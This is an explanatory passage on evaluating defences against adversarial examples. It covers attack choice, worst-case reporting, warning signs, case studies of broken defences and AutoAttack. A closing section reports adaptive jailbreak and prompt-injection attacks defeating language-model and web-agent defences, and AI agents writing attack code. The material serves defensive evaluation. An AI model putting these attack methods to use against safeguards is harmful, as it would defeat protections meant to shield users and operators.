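The evaluator starts with a gradient attack suited to the norm, such as PGD for $L_\infty$ or the Carlini and Wagner attack for $L_2$. BPDA handles parts of the defence that have no useful gradient, and EOT handles random parts. Carlini and colleagues say such attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and they suggest trying at least ten random starting points.

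Gradient-free attacks can be used to check whether a defence's gradients are misleading. One of the thirteen defences tested by Tramèr and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy when it was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes per step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. However, gradient-free attacks can need over 100,000 queries and do poorly against defences that use randomness, so their failure in these cases is only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

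Transfer attacks do not use the defended model's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. They make an exception for source models nearly identical to the target. Many compressed models fall under this exception, since PGD examples transfer almost completely to some 8-bit copies that inherited the original's weights. For such a copy, a transfer attack from the original is one of the best tests.

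BIM, PGD and the momentum attack are too similar to count as separate checks.

### Count an input as broken if any attack succeeds

An attacker with several methods needs only one of them to work on a given image. The table gives a made-up example with six images that the model classifies correctly before any attack.

| Image | PGD | Square Attack | Transfer attack | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
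| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | right | right | right | right |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **67%** | **67%** | **17%** |

The best single attack leaves the model at 50% accuracy, but only one image in six survives all three. If $c(x)$ is 1 when the model classifies $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $a(x)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces, then

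$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; c(a(x)) \;\leq\; \min_{a}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; c(a(x))$$

The left side is the per-input worst case, which Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting. They add that the two sides are often close, because a strong attack usually succeeds on most of the images that weaker ones do.

For a randomised defence, the evaluator should retest the attack's final images with new random draws. One of the thirteen defences misclassified clean images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attack with enough attempts would eventually appear to succeed by luck.

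### Report accuracy against distortion

The evaluator repeats the test at several distortion limits and plots accuracy against the limit, because models that perform equally at one limit can differ widely at another. For example, two models might both have 50% accuracy at 8/255, but 5% and 40% at 10/255.

An attack that minimises distortion gives the whole curve of accuracy against distortion limit in one run. If it fools the model on 300 of 1,000 correctly classified images with an $L_2$ distortion of 0.5 or less, accuracy on those 1,000 images at a limit of 0.5 is 70%, and the evaluator can calculate accuracy at other limits in the same way. PGD needs a separate run for each limit or a binary search for each image.

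The curve of accuracy against distortion should extend until accuracy reaches 0%. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, so the useful figure is the median distortion required.

### Warning signs

Certain results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if an attack is working properly.

| Warning sign | What it usually reveals |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterated one | The iterated attack has a fault, such as too large a step |
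| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The defence masks its gradients |
| Unlimited distortion doesn't give 100% success | The attack is broken, because it could simply replace the image with one of another class |
| More steps still raise the success rate | The attack has not converged |
| A larger distortion limit lowers the success rate | The attack is searching badly, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one did |
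| An adaptive attack does no better than a static one | The attack doesn't target what makes the defence work |
| Random noise fools the model where the attack failed | The attack is missing easy examples |

The first sign applies only to direct attacks, since FGSM can beat BIM in a transfer test.

Designers have sometimes misread these signs. One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble, had unstable gradients because its code took an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically. Its designers argued that the fall in accuracy at larger $L_\infty$ limits showed the defence wasn't masking gradients, but accuracy was still almost 40% at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image plain grey.

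Another defence mixes each image with several others and averages the predictions. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defence and about 57% against an adaptive attacker, whose examples they made by averaging the results of several failed attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the full mixing process at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, little more than the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

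Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies their checklist, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences do not.

### Two of the thirteen cases

Tramèr and colleagues write that nearly all of the thirteen defences had undergone adaptive attacks, although by their own account at least three had not, including the mixed-precision vote of Sen and colleagues. Even so, most of the designers knew that they should attack their own defences and still overestimated how robust those defences were.

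The first case is one of the full-precision ensembles trained to make different errors. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01 fell from a reported 48% to 0%. Some of its designers' other results looked odd. At a limit of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, and BIM tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting points. The designers had run these attacks for only ten steps.

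Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' code and strengthened the attack a little at a time:

| Change to the attack | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it had converged. It still missed adversarial examples that another attack found by starting from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moving back towards the original. Convergence therefore shows only that running the same attack for longer won't help.

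The second case resembles feature squeezing. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures the $L_1$ distance between the model's class probabilities before and after. It also counts the attack steps needed to change the prediction, and flags the image if either number is too high. An adversarial example near the decision boundary fails the noise test, while one far past it takes too many steps to change.

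The designers tried to fool both tests with a loss that summed four terms. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an optimiser could satisfy all four at once. They also noticed that, at a limit of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% of the time with a loss based on the gap between logits. These two losses normally give results within a few percentage points of each other.

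The gap arose because the designers' code for PGD used the gradient itself instead of its sign. When a model is very confident, the gradient of the usual loss can be as small as 0.00001, so each step barely changes the image. The detector's step counter had the same flaw.

The successful attack used no combined loss. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$ with ordinary PGD, then searched the straight line between it and the clean image $x$:

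$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

This line often contains an image that withstands noise but is close enough to the boundary to pass the step test. Trying 1,000 values of $\alpha$ sometimes missed it, because the right value could be below 0.0001. A binary search reaches that precision in 14 halvings. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the examples.

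### What AutoAttack standardises

Designers can make a defence look good by choosing too few steps or a poor step size, often without meaning to. AutoAttack removes those choices. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, fixed its settings for all datasets, models and norms, and it reports the per-input worst case over four attacks:

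- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the usual loss
- the same attack with a loss based on ratios of differences between logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients

The second loss helps when a network's logits are very far apart. One of the thirteen defences typically produced a top logit near 0 and others near −200. Since $e^{-200}$ is too small for a 32-bit number, the softmax can give the top class a probability of exactly 1, and the usual loss then has a gradient of zero. The second loss avoids this problem because it uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't depend on the logits' scale.

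Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining attacks. On some models, one attack fails badly while another still works, and two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test for an ordinary differentiable network. But evaluators can't apply it directly to a detector such as feature squeezing, and it did poorly against randomised defences such as DiffPure. It was also run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely.

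Quantised models need particular care because three of the four attacks use gradients. If a copy rounds its activations and the evaluator hasn't added a straight-through estimator, only Square Attack still works. Relying on that attack alone made Costa and Pinto's 8-bit copy look far more robust than it was.

### Planting known adversarial examples

An evaluator can check an attack by running it on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences that others have already broken and on deliberately weakened models. Zimmermann and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 by slightly modifying the defended network so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the defence works.

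A linear model offers a simple test because the right answer is easy to calculate. If the model chooses between two classes by the sign of $s = w \cdot x + b$, the smallest $L_\infty$ change that reaches the boundary is

$$\frac{|s|}{\|w\|_1}$$

as long as no pixel leaves its valid range. With 784 weights of average magnitude 0.05 and a score of 2, that is 2/39.2, or about 0.051. An attack that needs 0.1 has used about twice the necessary distortion.

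Raising the feature-squeezing threshold to 2, the highest possible score, makes the detector accept every image. An adaptive attack should then do as well as a standard attack on the undefended model. If it does worse, its extra loss terms are hindering it.

The planted examples should be about as hard to find as real ones. Even a strong attack would fail to find a hidden trigger that responds only to one exact pattern of pixels. If ordinary PGD can find the planted examples easily, the test won't show whether an attack can overcome the defence's rounding or randomness.

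### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. That is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but it doesn't rule out a program that inspects a defence and changes the attack to suit it.

Early attempts to automate adaptive attacks searched through combinations of known attacks. Yao and colleagues built a tool for this in 2021. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of which AutoAttack attacks to combine. Such a search can find a better combination, but it wouldn't produce the new loss that a detector may require. The same paper describes RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack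 alongside the best known figure. If the best known figure is lower, AutoAttack overestimated the model's robustness.

Language models can also write attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models could break published defences without human help. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers to 46 whose code they could run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its clean value.

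Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real implementations (about 21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises (54%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises (75%) but did worse on the real code, where the paper gives its total as 6 in some places and 9 in another. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

The researchers divided the task into four stages, which show where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck:

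| Stage | Real implementations completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get FGSM to work | 13 |
| Get an iterated attack to work | 11 |

Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first stage, where the agent only had to run the defended model on an image. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. These are programming problems, and better coding agents could overcome them without understanding defences any better. The remaining failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixels, which ran without error but gave the attack no useful direction.

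The results date from March 2025, and both Claude models are now several generations old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. Even so, the results show that an agent can design some adaptive attacks unaided. A firm can therefore use an agent as a cheap first test. If the agent breaks the defence, the firm knows the defence is vulnerable, but if the agent fails, a person still needs to find out why.

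### The same problem in language-model defences

Researchers who defend language models have repeated the mistakes of early research on image models. Their defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful output, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Many of these researchers tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack.

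*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences with attacks chosen and tuned for each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The paper also reports a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

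Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people routinely outperform automated methods at attacking language models, so a good evaluation needs both human and automated attacks. This differs from image classifiers, where a short program usually finds adversarial examples far better than a person can.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later tested defences for agents that browse the web on a user's behalf, letting attackers adapt malicious web pages to each defence. The attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across ten defence set-ups for agents that work from screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven set-ups for agents that also read the page's code.

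### Do real attackers know this much?

A firm may object that no outsider knows its detector's thresholds or has the time to design an attack around them. Most criminals would probably try something simpler first. Carlini and colleagues accept that an evaluation should depend on its purpose, and that protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders calls for different tests than measuring a car's worst-case errors.

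The objection is weak for software on a phone that anyone can buy. It is stronger for a model on a server, but an attacker who knows only how the defence works can still do a lot. The attackers in the web-agent test knew the design of each defence but had no access to its weights.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses image classifiers to test a defence for online services that return class scores. The defence leaves the predicted class unchanged but alters the scores, so that the attacker's measured loss sometimes rises when the true loss falls. The defended model had 61.7% accuracy under a standard attack. Accuracy fell to 41.5% when the attack switched between lowering and raising the measured loss whenever progress stalled. The modified attack needed no weights or gradients. Fu and colleagues' replacement defence held up better in their own tests, but it also needs independent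 scrutiny.

The amount of computation an attack requires is also a poor safeguard. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They contrast such a defence with cryptography, where an attack would take more computation than current technology can deliver.

Full-knowledge tests are useful even when nobody is likely to attack. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, whereas an adaptive search looks for it directly.

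A firm can still measure what a less informed attacker would achieve, for instance to decide how urgently to replace a server model. It should report that result with its assumptions, such as a limit of 10,000 queries or no access to the phone copy. If the phone copy later leaks, only the full-knowledge result still applies.
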